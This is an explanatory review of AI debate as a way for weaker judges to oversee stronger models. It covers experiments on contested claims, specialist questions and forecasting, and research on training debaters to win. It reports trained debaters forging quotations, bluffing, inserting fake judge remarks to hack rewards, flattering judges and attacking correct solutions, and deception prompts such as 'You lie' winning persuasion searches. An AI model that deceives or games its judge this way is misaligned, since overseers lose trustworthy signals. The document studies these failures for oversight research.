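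The debaters would disagree about what these facts show. The agents presented negative results from little data as real findings, and the reviewers thought the conclusions did not follow. No document states how much data is enough. The reviewers' verdicts are the closest thing to an answer key, but the reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Asking more reviewers would not necessarily help. NeurIPS has twice had two committees assess the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Kirgis and colleagues regard the agents' papers as unambiguously poor, so disagreement between reviewers matters more for borderline work.

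Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. Nobody can yet check whether they gave up on a good idea, because someone would have to do the research to find out whether those goals were achievable.

A critic would probably have found most of the flaws. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A judge would then have to decide whether a caveat was enough, which depends on the standards of the field. According to Barnes and Christiano, this kind of expert knowledge is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

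### Policy: will a congestion charge cut emissions?

Take an invented city that is considering a charge for driving into its centre. Both debaters accept that the charge would stop 10,000 car trips through the centre each day, and that each trip now emits 2 kg of carbon dioxide. Some of the drivers would take an existing bus or stay at home, which adds no emissions. The others would drive around the centre, and the longer route emits 3 kg. If *s* is the share of drivers who go around, the daily change in tonnes is

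change = 10 × (3*s* − 2).

If 30% of them go around, emissions fall by 11 tonnes a day, but if 80% do, emissions rise by 4 tonnes. The charge cuts emissions only if *s* is below two thirds. The debate has narrowed to one number, *s*, as Irving and colleagues intended, but nobody can look it up because no driver has yet faced the charge.

| Point at issue | What the judge could consult | What remains open |
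|---|---|---|
| Traffic today | Road counters | Little, if the counters work |
| Share of drivers who would go around | A survey (40%) and a traffic model (75%) | Which of them to believe |
| Effect after the charge begins | Later measurements | What emissions would have been without it |
| Whether a cut justifies the cost to drivers | Residents' opinions | How to weigh one group against another |

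One debater can quote the survey and the other the model, and both quotations would be genuine. In the simple model of quotations from earlier, *p* and *q* are both close to 1 here, so the judge can do little better than guess from certification alone. The debaters can still help her compare the sources by raising points she could check. One might point out that the survey asked drivers what they intended to do and did not observe them. The other might show that the model assumes an outdated fuel price.

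She would then have to combine what she had learned, and Irving and colleagues are unsure how well debate handles this. They suggest having one debater summarize all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the considerations simply add up, but they don't know whether it works in general. Simulations that involve chance are also difficult, because a dishonest debater could present a run of the traffic model in which every step is plausible but the overall result is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues know of no general remedy for this.

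The conclusion is also unstable, because one source puts *s* above two thirds and another puts it below. The answer therefore depends on which of them is wrong, and an honest prover might be unable to win even with the right answer. If every source put *s* between 30% and 50%, a mistake in one of them would hardly matter.

No evidence would settle the last row of the table. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which also presents debate as a way to supervise AI, predicts that people and cultures will still disagree about which actions are good after unlimited reflection. It recommends that an AI system facing such a dispute choose an action that is reasonable under any of the competing views, or leave the matter for people to deliberate further. A judge could at least learn from the debate which part of her decision is about facts.

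### Beyond human ability: is this proof correct?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some contain claimed solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Suppose a judge has to decide whether one of these manuscripts proves its theorem.

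The judge might have an excellent check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. Unlike a quotation check, Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, and the judge can rely on it without understanding the proof. She would still need someone to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI had formalized the proofs in an earlier release of ten results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, so the larger release is less thoroughly checked.

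OpenAI acknowledges that proofs without a Lean version could contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* describes how OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A wrong sign is the kind of small claim a debate should end on, provided that someone finds it. The case also illustrates how unstable mathematics is, since one wrong symbol led to the withdrawal of three papers.

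Irving and colleagues had imagined such a debate in 2018. Alice says that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is in Lemma 23.8. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they reach an inference so simple that the judge can check it without understanding its terms. Alice can't keep moving to new objections, because she has said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues admit that readers may find this procedure uncomfortable, and ask whether people are good at checking statements full of unfamiliar words. The procedure also requires Alice to have found the mistake. If she only suspects there is one somewhere, the judge faces an obfuscated argument.

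Even specialists struggle with some of the manuscripts. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) says a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release, and its response described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". A judge who heard only the two models' conflicting opinions would not learn which was right.

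A correct proof may still not be new. According to Scientific American, mathematicians found that the key step in a result by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A debater who knew the literature could show those papers to the judge.

Sources also conflict about the release itself. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them. Each side of a debate over this could support its answer with a verified quotation.

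People outside OpenAI cannot yet check how the model produced the results. The company says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it has not published the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that such claims should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the work.

Superhuman work is easier to check in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof that no person understands. There is currently no program that can check a superhuman plan to run an economy or prevent a war.

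### How far the premise holds

The third premise is mostly true if read literally, because no single text settles any of these questions, apart from theorems with a Lean proof. But critics need the stronger claim that the judge would have nothing to check, and that is false in all three cases. She could check logs, datasets, surveys, models and earlier papers. There are many of these sources, they are sometimes wrong or in conflict, and they often don't cover the point that decides the question.

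The quotation experiments are unrealistic mainly because they give the debaters one short text that contains all the evidence. In research or policy, a supervisor can still check a decisive fact once a debater has found it, but the honest debater has to search much more material, and the fact may not exist yet.

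## How can debate be tested without one authoritative text?

Without the short text, an experimenter loses an easy way to check whether the judge was right. In their 2026 study of scientific developments, Carro and colleagues point out that oversight matters most when people must assess issues outside their expertise, which is also when verification becomes difficult. The experimenter therefore needs a question whose answer is settled enough to grade the judge, but the debate must not contain anything that settles it for the judge.

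Some work is hard to grade. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which had people judge debates about detective stories, notes that assessing a scientific explanation or a new hypothesis often takes more than checking a final answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project from a loose description. Even an expert would find the full result very difficult to judge directly, so her grade would be an unreliable answer key.

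Experimenters can withhold the authoritative source from the debaters and the judge and still grade the verdict, as long as they know the correct answer themselves. Suppose two debaters argue about whether an old map is a forgery. A laboratory has dated the ink, but the experimenter keeps its report from the debaters and the judge. The experimenter can then check the verdict against the report. If no laboratory had tested the ink, the experimenter could only record which debater the judge believed.

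### Many sources of unequal quality

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The claims came from a dataset whose true-or-false labels are based on experts' checks against journal articles. The researchers kept claims that had a plausible false version, did not give away the answer in their wording, and touched on existing beliefs that might affect people's judgement.

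The debaters argued from web pages. For each claim, the researchers took the top 15 search results and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts into passages long enough to cite. They collected factual sources for the true side and misinformation for the false side. GPT-4o played both debaters for three rounds, and the judge could question them after each one. The judge couldn't open the sources and had to rely on what the debaters said about them.

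Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19. The other half were skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Before and after each one, they said whether they thought the claim was true. The table shows how often they were right.

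| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven percentage points. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for the mainstream judges but not statistically significant for the skeptics. Consultants did the most damage when they argued for a wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one. In those 140 sessions, only 49.3% of the judges were still right at the end.

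The comparison with consultancy has a weakness, because the judges of debates were more practised and probably more careful. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Selection can't explain everything, since model judges also did better with debate, by 19 points in the case of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It also matters less for the seven-point gain, which compares the same judges before and after a debate.

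The judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured it by the Brier score, the average of (*o* − *p*)², where *p* is the stated probability that something is true and *o* is 1 if it is true and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out. The judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. If their ratings are read as probabilities, they would have scored better after consultancy by always saying 50%, and even after debate they did only slightly better than that.

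GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time when it judged debates between copies of itself. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it the beliefs and background of one of the human judges and let the debaters see them. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7%, close to GPT-4o's original 69.8%. The researchers also tested 184 climate claims, about four fifths of them true, but only with model judges.

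The judge still learns something in this design, even though it has no certified text. But the researchers used the answer key to sort the sources before the debate began, which nobody could do for an open question. They report that factual sources were abundant, while finding misinformation often took targeted searches of unreliable sites. The evidence on the web therefore favoured the true answer on these claims, as the stories probably did in the QuALITY experiments. When good studies disagree, both debaters can cite respectable sources. Because GPT-4o had expanded the extracts, a debater might also cite words that appear on no web page, although the researchers say they took care to keep the passages faithful.

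### A tool that the judge lacks

The calculator experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and three stronger models as debaters. Two of the debaters, both versions of Claude 3.5, argued both with and without a calculator, and the judge did not have one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote a plausible wrong solution to each problem.

Their main contribution is a different way of scoring the results, because judge accuracy can make a useless protocol look good. In open consultancy, for example, a judge could believe everything the consultant says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to such problems over 90% of the time in a quick test, so with Claude as the consultant, this judge would be over 90% accurate without overseeing anything.

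Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore ask how much better a model does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. They run the protocol twice. Let *p*(T) be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and *p*(F) the probability that she gives to the false answer when the model argues for that. The agent score difference is

log *p*(T) − log *p*(F).

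If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the natural logs of those probabilities differ by about 0.29, so honesty scores higher. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. This measure suits a supervisor who wants to use the verdicts for training, since training reinforces whatever scores higher. It also avoids guessing how often a consultant would choose to lie.

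The logarithm of a zero probability is infinite, so the published results use a version based on the Brier score. Its published formula simplifies to 2 × (*p*(T) − *p*(F)), which makes the results easier to read.

| Protocol | Published score difference | Implied *p*(T) − *p*(F) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
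| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than the judge working alone. In a debate where both sides speak at once, *p*(F) is 1 − *p*(T), so the figures imply that the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 85%, compared with about 81% alone. The gap was much larger between debate and consultancy, where dishonest consultants were nearly as persuasive as honest ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute this to the conversation between judge and consultant, because a single argument without questions did far less harm. But the consultants also had different instructions from the models that wrote single arguments, so the conversation may not be the only cause.

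The calculator probably made little difference. The model that wrote the wrong solutions was told to avoid arithmetic mistakes, because debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make them, and to make conceptual errors instead, such as applying the wrong method. A calculator seldom exposes such errors. The published scores also don't separate debaters who had a calculator from those who didn't. A better test of a gap in tools would use questions where the decisive fact comes from a tool that only the debaters have, such as a program they can run.

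Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call their experiment small and demonstrative. They would like to see the worst score difference as well as the average, because a method that rewards honesty on most questions could still reward a rare, catastrophic lie. Both figures require an answer key. They also suggest replacing the labels "true" and "false" with ratings of quality, which would extend the method to open-ended work, though somebody would have to supply the ratings.

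### Questions with no agreed answer

Rahman and colleagues required claims that reliable sources could settle. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead used moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They argue that debate needs testing on such questions too, because poor training signals there could make models flatter people or reinforce biases.

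Without an answer key, the researchers needed another way to tell an honest debater from a dishonest one. They held that a speaker lies only if it believes its claim is false. They questioned four models five times on each of 300 scenarios and treated each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the scenarios and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

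Before some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it. Models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description. The actual judge did not have the described personality and had instructions to be objective, so this part of the experiment measured only how debaters try to please a judge.

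The models did better with the judge when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. In one format, the judge ruled on each scenario 24 times, with different debaters and the order of arguments swapped, and picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that the judge's opinions probably mattered a good deal. If the debaters shared those opinions, as similarly trained models might, they would win more often when sincere because the judge already agreed with them.

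An experiment without an answer key can still reveal some errors. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Speaking second doesn't make a moral view more correct, so this is a fault in the judge or the protocol, whatever the right answer is. An experimenter could look for similar faults in policy debates, for example by checking whether a verdict changes when the debaters swap places or the question is reworded. Passing these tests would not show that the verdicts were right, since a judge who always sided with the more cautious option would also pass.

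*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) departs further from the original method by using no judge. Two or three language models form opinions on an open-ended question, then answer one another in friendly, neutral or hostile tones. The experimenters record whether each model's position changes at a given turn and over the whole debate. This is a useful measure of influence, but a model that changes its position may have moved towards a worse answer.

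### Answers that arrive later

Debate can be tested on forecasting questions, because nobody knows the answer during the debate but the judge's forecast can be scored later. Suppose two debaters argue about whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June. The judge gives a probability of 60% before the debate and 75% after it. If the bank raises rates, her squared error falls from 0.16 to about 0.06. If it doesn't, her error rises from 0.36 to about 0.56. Comparing her average error before and after debates on many questions would show whether they improved her forecasts. This average, called the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities, as does the logarithmic score used in the New York University experiment.

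The same design would work for replications. Debaters could argue about whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the study, and researchers would then score the judge's decision against the new result. The debaters could cite data, methods and earlier studies, but no document would contain the answer. This task is much closer to overseeing research than answering a question about a short story is.

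Nobody appears to have published a judged debate on either kind of question. The closest experiment is *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), which examines whether language models forecast better after reviewing one another's predictions. Each model first works alone, describing how an unresolved question could end in a yes or a no and giving a probability. No judge decides between the models, so the experiment tests deliberation among forecasters, not whether a weaker system can supervise a stronger one.

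In a forecasting debate, neither debater would know the answer, so the experimenter could not assign one of them to defend the truth. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, the debater with the better case will still turn out wrong one time in five. This noise means the experiment would need many questions. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, an experimenter would need roughly 350 forecasts with debate and another 350 without. For comparison, Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates in about six months.

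Waiting also settles only some questions. For example, nobody could measure what emissions would have been without the congestion charge. A replication can fail because the second team made a mistake. And a supervisor may need a verdict on a ten-year plan long before it ends.

### Answers that specialists know

Specialists can supply an answer key for questions that laypeople cannot judge. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used questions with two possible answers about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a single-turn debate.

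People who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 69%. By a rough calculation, that difference could easily be chance. The model answering alone scored 75%, so the participants could have done as well or better by accepting whatever it said. One turn without rebuttal is a weak form of debate, and Recchia and colleagues say their results don't count against longer debates.

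They also found a reason to distrust some gains in accuracy. In an earlier study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model had answered exam questions better than either could alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they found that people who questioned the model for longer were right less often. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. With invented numbers, suppose someone knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, which gives her 65% alone. If the model gets 75% of every kind of question right, deferring on the unknown ones gives her

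0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.825, or 82.5%.

A judge can beat the model without catching any of its mistakes. An experiment with specialist questions therefore needs to report how often judges reject the model's wrong answers, as well as their overall accuracy.

In the main study, which had no debates, participants read GPT-4's answers and then researched the questions online. Half of them also received suggestions from the model about what to look up, but the suggestions did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, perhaps because nobody was pointing out the evidence on the other side.

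*Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of this work, says its authors knew of no oversight protocol that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser. Rahman's and Carro's experiments with humans do not fill this gap, because they assigned their consultants a side.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested debate on three sets of expert-level questions, including GPQA. They call hiding reference material an artificial barrier, and instead used judges weaker than the debaters. They selected questions on which two strong models gave different answers, one of them correct. When each model had to defend its first answer, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, no better than chance.

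Their alternative allows the models to change their minds. After each exchange, the two models look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. With this procedure, the judge was right 62.1% of the time. If the judge accepts any answer on which the models agree, her accuracy is roughly

P(both end up right) + P(they still disagree) × *q*,

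where *q* is her chance of choosing correctly between two competing answers. With invented numbers, suppose that both models end up right on 50% of the questions, both end up wrong on 25% and they still disagree on 25%. A judge who can only guess between them would be right 62.5% of the time. In a debate they always disagree, so she would be right half the time.

The improvement can therefore come entirely from the stronger models rather than the judge. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and accept that a dishonest model would threaten both their method and debate. Their result is evidence against using debate for hard questions when the judge is weak and there is nothing to quote, but their remedy depends on the models being honest, which oversight is supposed to check.

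In all these experiments, specialists supply the answers to questions with a fixed set of options. No specialist grades open-ended research that a judge has approved or rejected after a debate. Grading such research would be closer to real oversight, but specialists might disagree about the grade, as NeurIPS reviewers often do.

The table's last column lists which of the three complaints each design addresses: that the judge lacks only information, that software certifies the evidence, and that the question has an answer key.

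| Design | What the judge lacks | Certified evidence | Who grades | Complaints answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested claims (Rahman and colleagues) | The web sources, and expertise | None | Experts, from journal articles | Certification |
| Gap in tools (Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues) | A calculator that some debaters have, and some ability | No quotations | The dataset's answers | Information (in part), certification |
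| Debaters' beliefs (Carro and colleagues) | Some ability, though the gap is small | None | Nobody | All three, but without measuring accuracy |
| Law, surgery and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | Specialist knowledge | None | An existing answer key | Information (in part), certification |
| Expert-level exams (Jiang and colleagues) | Knowledge and ability | None | An existing answer key | Information, certification |
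| Forecasts and replications (apparently untried) | Whatever the experimenter chooses | None needed | Later events | Certification, and the key in part, since no answer exists during the debate |

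## Does the answer change when debaters are trained to win?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Two copies of a model argue, the judge picks a winner, and training makes speeches like the winner's more likely. Most experiments so far have only prompted models to debate, so the debaters used whatever tactics they already had. The models that argued about imaginary continents could have invented facts, but in the one published exchange they showed some restraint. Training could remove that restraint, because it strengthens any tactic that wins, even one the model had rarely used.

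A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a debater bluffs in 1% of its speeches, and that a bluff wins 60% of the time while its other speeches win 50%. In a prompted experiment, the bluffs would raise its win rate by a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. Now suppose that each round of training changes the share of bluffs in proportion to how often they win. The odds of a bluff start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per round. After *n* rounds they are

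odds = 1.2ⁿ / 99,

which passes 1 at the 26th round. From then on, most speeches are bluffs.

If the bluff is a forged quotation and a quotation check pushes its win rate below 50%, the odds shrink instead. The check could therefore matter more in training than in a single prompted debate, but it would not catch other kinds of bluff. Training might also make honest debaters better at finding the decisive passage.

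### Training with a hidden story

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a small Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate on QuALITY. The model first learned to imitate transcripts from the experiments of Michael and Khan, then debated copies of itself. At each turn, one side wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in that side's answer, whether or not the answer was correct. As usual, the researchers hid the story from the judge and checked the debaters' quotations.

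The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on the verdicts of human judges. They did this partly because the ordinary model sided with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants are right only half the time.

Self-play made the debaters more persuasive, raising their win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%. It also made the judge about four percentage points more accurate, with gains on easy and hard questions. Consultants became more persuasive too. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before this training and about half the time afterwards, but its accuracy did not improve.

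Debaters and consultants also learned to use quotations differently. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words than before self-play. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Both had the same quotation check, so the check alone did not teach debaters to quote more. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent's well-supported speech makes an unsupported one look weak. They also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Its preferences among debaters were almost the same as the trained judge's, but its preferences among consultants matched much less closely, probably because the consultants had learned tricks that worked on the trained judge in particular.

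To find out where debate's advantage came from, the researchers added two stronger versions of consultancy.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge did nine points better with a debate than with one consultant, and two consultants who couldn't see each other's arguments were enough to gain seven of those points. Debates with one speech per side worked as well as debates with two, so rebuttal seems to have added little. The judge benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers. That evidence came from the story, which fits the critics' view that these experiments depend heavily on it.

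Even trained debaters stretched genuine quotations. In one published debate about why a family was travelling together through space, one debater argued that they wanted to make money. It quoted the grandfather's complaint that this year's model of their vehicle was no good, and presented this as disappointment with an investment.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) searched for winning tactics without changing the model. They started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. The deception prompts included "You invent data" and "You lie". Debaters using these prompts argued about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the weaker half of the prompts in each family and had a model write variations on the rest. In one family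 of deliberately bad prompts, which served as a control, they discarded the stronger half instead. They repeated this for 20 generations.

Reedi and colleagues compared a search that selected prompts for persuasion with one that rewarded pairs of prompts for helping the judge find the right answer. They mainly measured the gap between the judge's accuracy on the questions used in the search and its accuracy on new ones. Selecting for persuasion gave a smaller gap in 83% of the conditions, by up to 13.9 percentage points. They conclude that competition produces reasoning that transfers better to new questions.

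The gap is weak evidence for that. A search that selects prompts for accuracy on three questions will find some that happen to do well on those three, so their accuracy will almost certainly fall on new questions. A search for persuasiveness never uses the correct answers, so it has less opportunity to overfit to them. Accuracy on the new questions is more informative, and prompts selected for persuasiveness often did as well there as those selected for accuracy, or better. Verdicts also tended to be more accurate when prompts were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.89 in one set of runs. But those runs used only ten questions, and including the deliberately bad prompts probably strengthened the correlation.

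In a longer example with 100 questions, rationality-based prompts led for most of the search, but deception-based prompts overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimizing for persuasion alone because it can reward deceptive strategies. Hiding a story from the judge did not prevent this.

A reliable final check may not prevent bad training outcomes either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a model with 1 billion parameters in the prover-estimator format, again on QuALITY. A much stronger model checked the last claim several times and took a majority vote. The debaters still settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but models this small may be too weak to debate in this format.

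### Training with nothing hidden

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge's verdicts provide the reward for training another model. The usual danger is reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors, so its reward rises while its work gets worse. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that untrained model judges are easy to exploit this way even on school mathematics.

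In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent could prevent reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged and solved about two thirds of the problems by itself. The debater they trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

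The researchers used three formats:

- **Solution only.** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- **Solution and critique.** Bob reads Alice's solution and criticizes it before the judge decides.
- **Solution, critique and rebuttal.** Alice also replies to Bob.

One model played both debaters, Alice and Bob. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

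They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP and FN be the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and TN and FP the numbers of wrong solutions that it rejects and accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge who guesses has an MCC of about 0. In an invented example, a judge sees 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones, and accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.63. If Alice then learns to write more convincingly and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 28 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.14. Her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.97, although she solves no more problems.

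In the solution-only runs, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined. In the runs with a critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solution only | 72.6% |
| Solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

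Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point higher peak. Someone training a model on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

Some of the delay in hacking may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. They also acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the higher peak, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. But slower training wouldn't explain why Alice learned such different habits with and without a critic. Without one, she learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks when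 training was 30% complete, and nearly all did later. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, Alice didn't learn to do this, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

Bob's behavior was less reassuring. In most runs, the researchers told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on the judge rejecting them. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew long, he won nearly every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players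 to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer in their summary, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The finished system keeps only Alice's first solution, so they don't mind if Bob lies, as long as facing him makes Alice's solutions better. They admit that his capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws fell short of this ideal.

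### A weaker judge and forged quotations

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems itself, so it depended more on the debaters. Its MCC held up best with solution, critique and rebuttal, second best without the rebuttal, and worst with only the solution. With the rebuttal, Alice became almost as accurate as she had with the normal judge and a single critique. A separate 2026 experiment, which picked the most successful of many sampled speeches instead of training the models, also found that longer debates were harder to exploit.

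When Bob gave one critique and Alice could not reply, he won over the weakened judge mainly by bluffing. He routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and he used bold type and capitals for emphasis. The judge had the problem and Alice's solution, so it could have checked the quotations. When Alice could reply, she also used bold type, capitals and accusations, but the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics.

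This is the clearest evidence that training makes forgery a bigger problem. The prompted debaters in earlier experiments had no lasting reason to forge, while Bob received a reward whenever a forgery worked. It also shows that a quotation check could be useful even when there is no hidden text. Software could compare Bob's quotations with the problem and the solution as easily as with a story.

The researchers also tried instructing the debaters to mislead. Alice was told to give wrong answers, but she gradually stopped obeying and solved the problems, presumably because a correct solution was easier to defend. When Bob was told to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict, he kept pointing to made-up arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge believed him. Alice still improved about as much as she did against a Bob with ordinary instructions.

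In another experiment, they used the known answers to reward Bob for convincing the normal judge of the truth, but he improved only slowly. When they rewarded him for classifying solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well. Bob could therefore often tell whether a solution was correct but had trouble convincing the judge. A calculation that the judge could trust might help an honest critic here, as a certified quotation does in a debate about a story.

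### Better solutions before a worse judge

Another group trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026, with a less favourable result for the judge. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters played both proposer and critic, and the judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen3 model. With the weaker judge, training with a critic raised the proposer's accuracy on new problems more than training without one, but less than rewarding correct answers did. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

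The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer format, where it spoke twice, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced the solution in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. Both judges increasingly rejected correct solutions, though the stronger judge did so more slowly. The researchers blame the rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and always spoke last.

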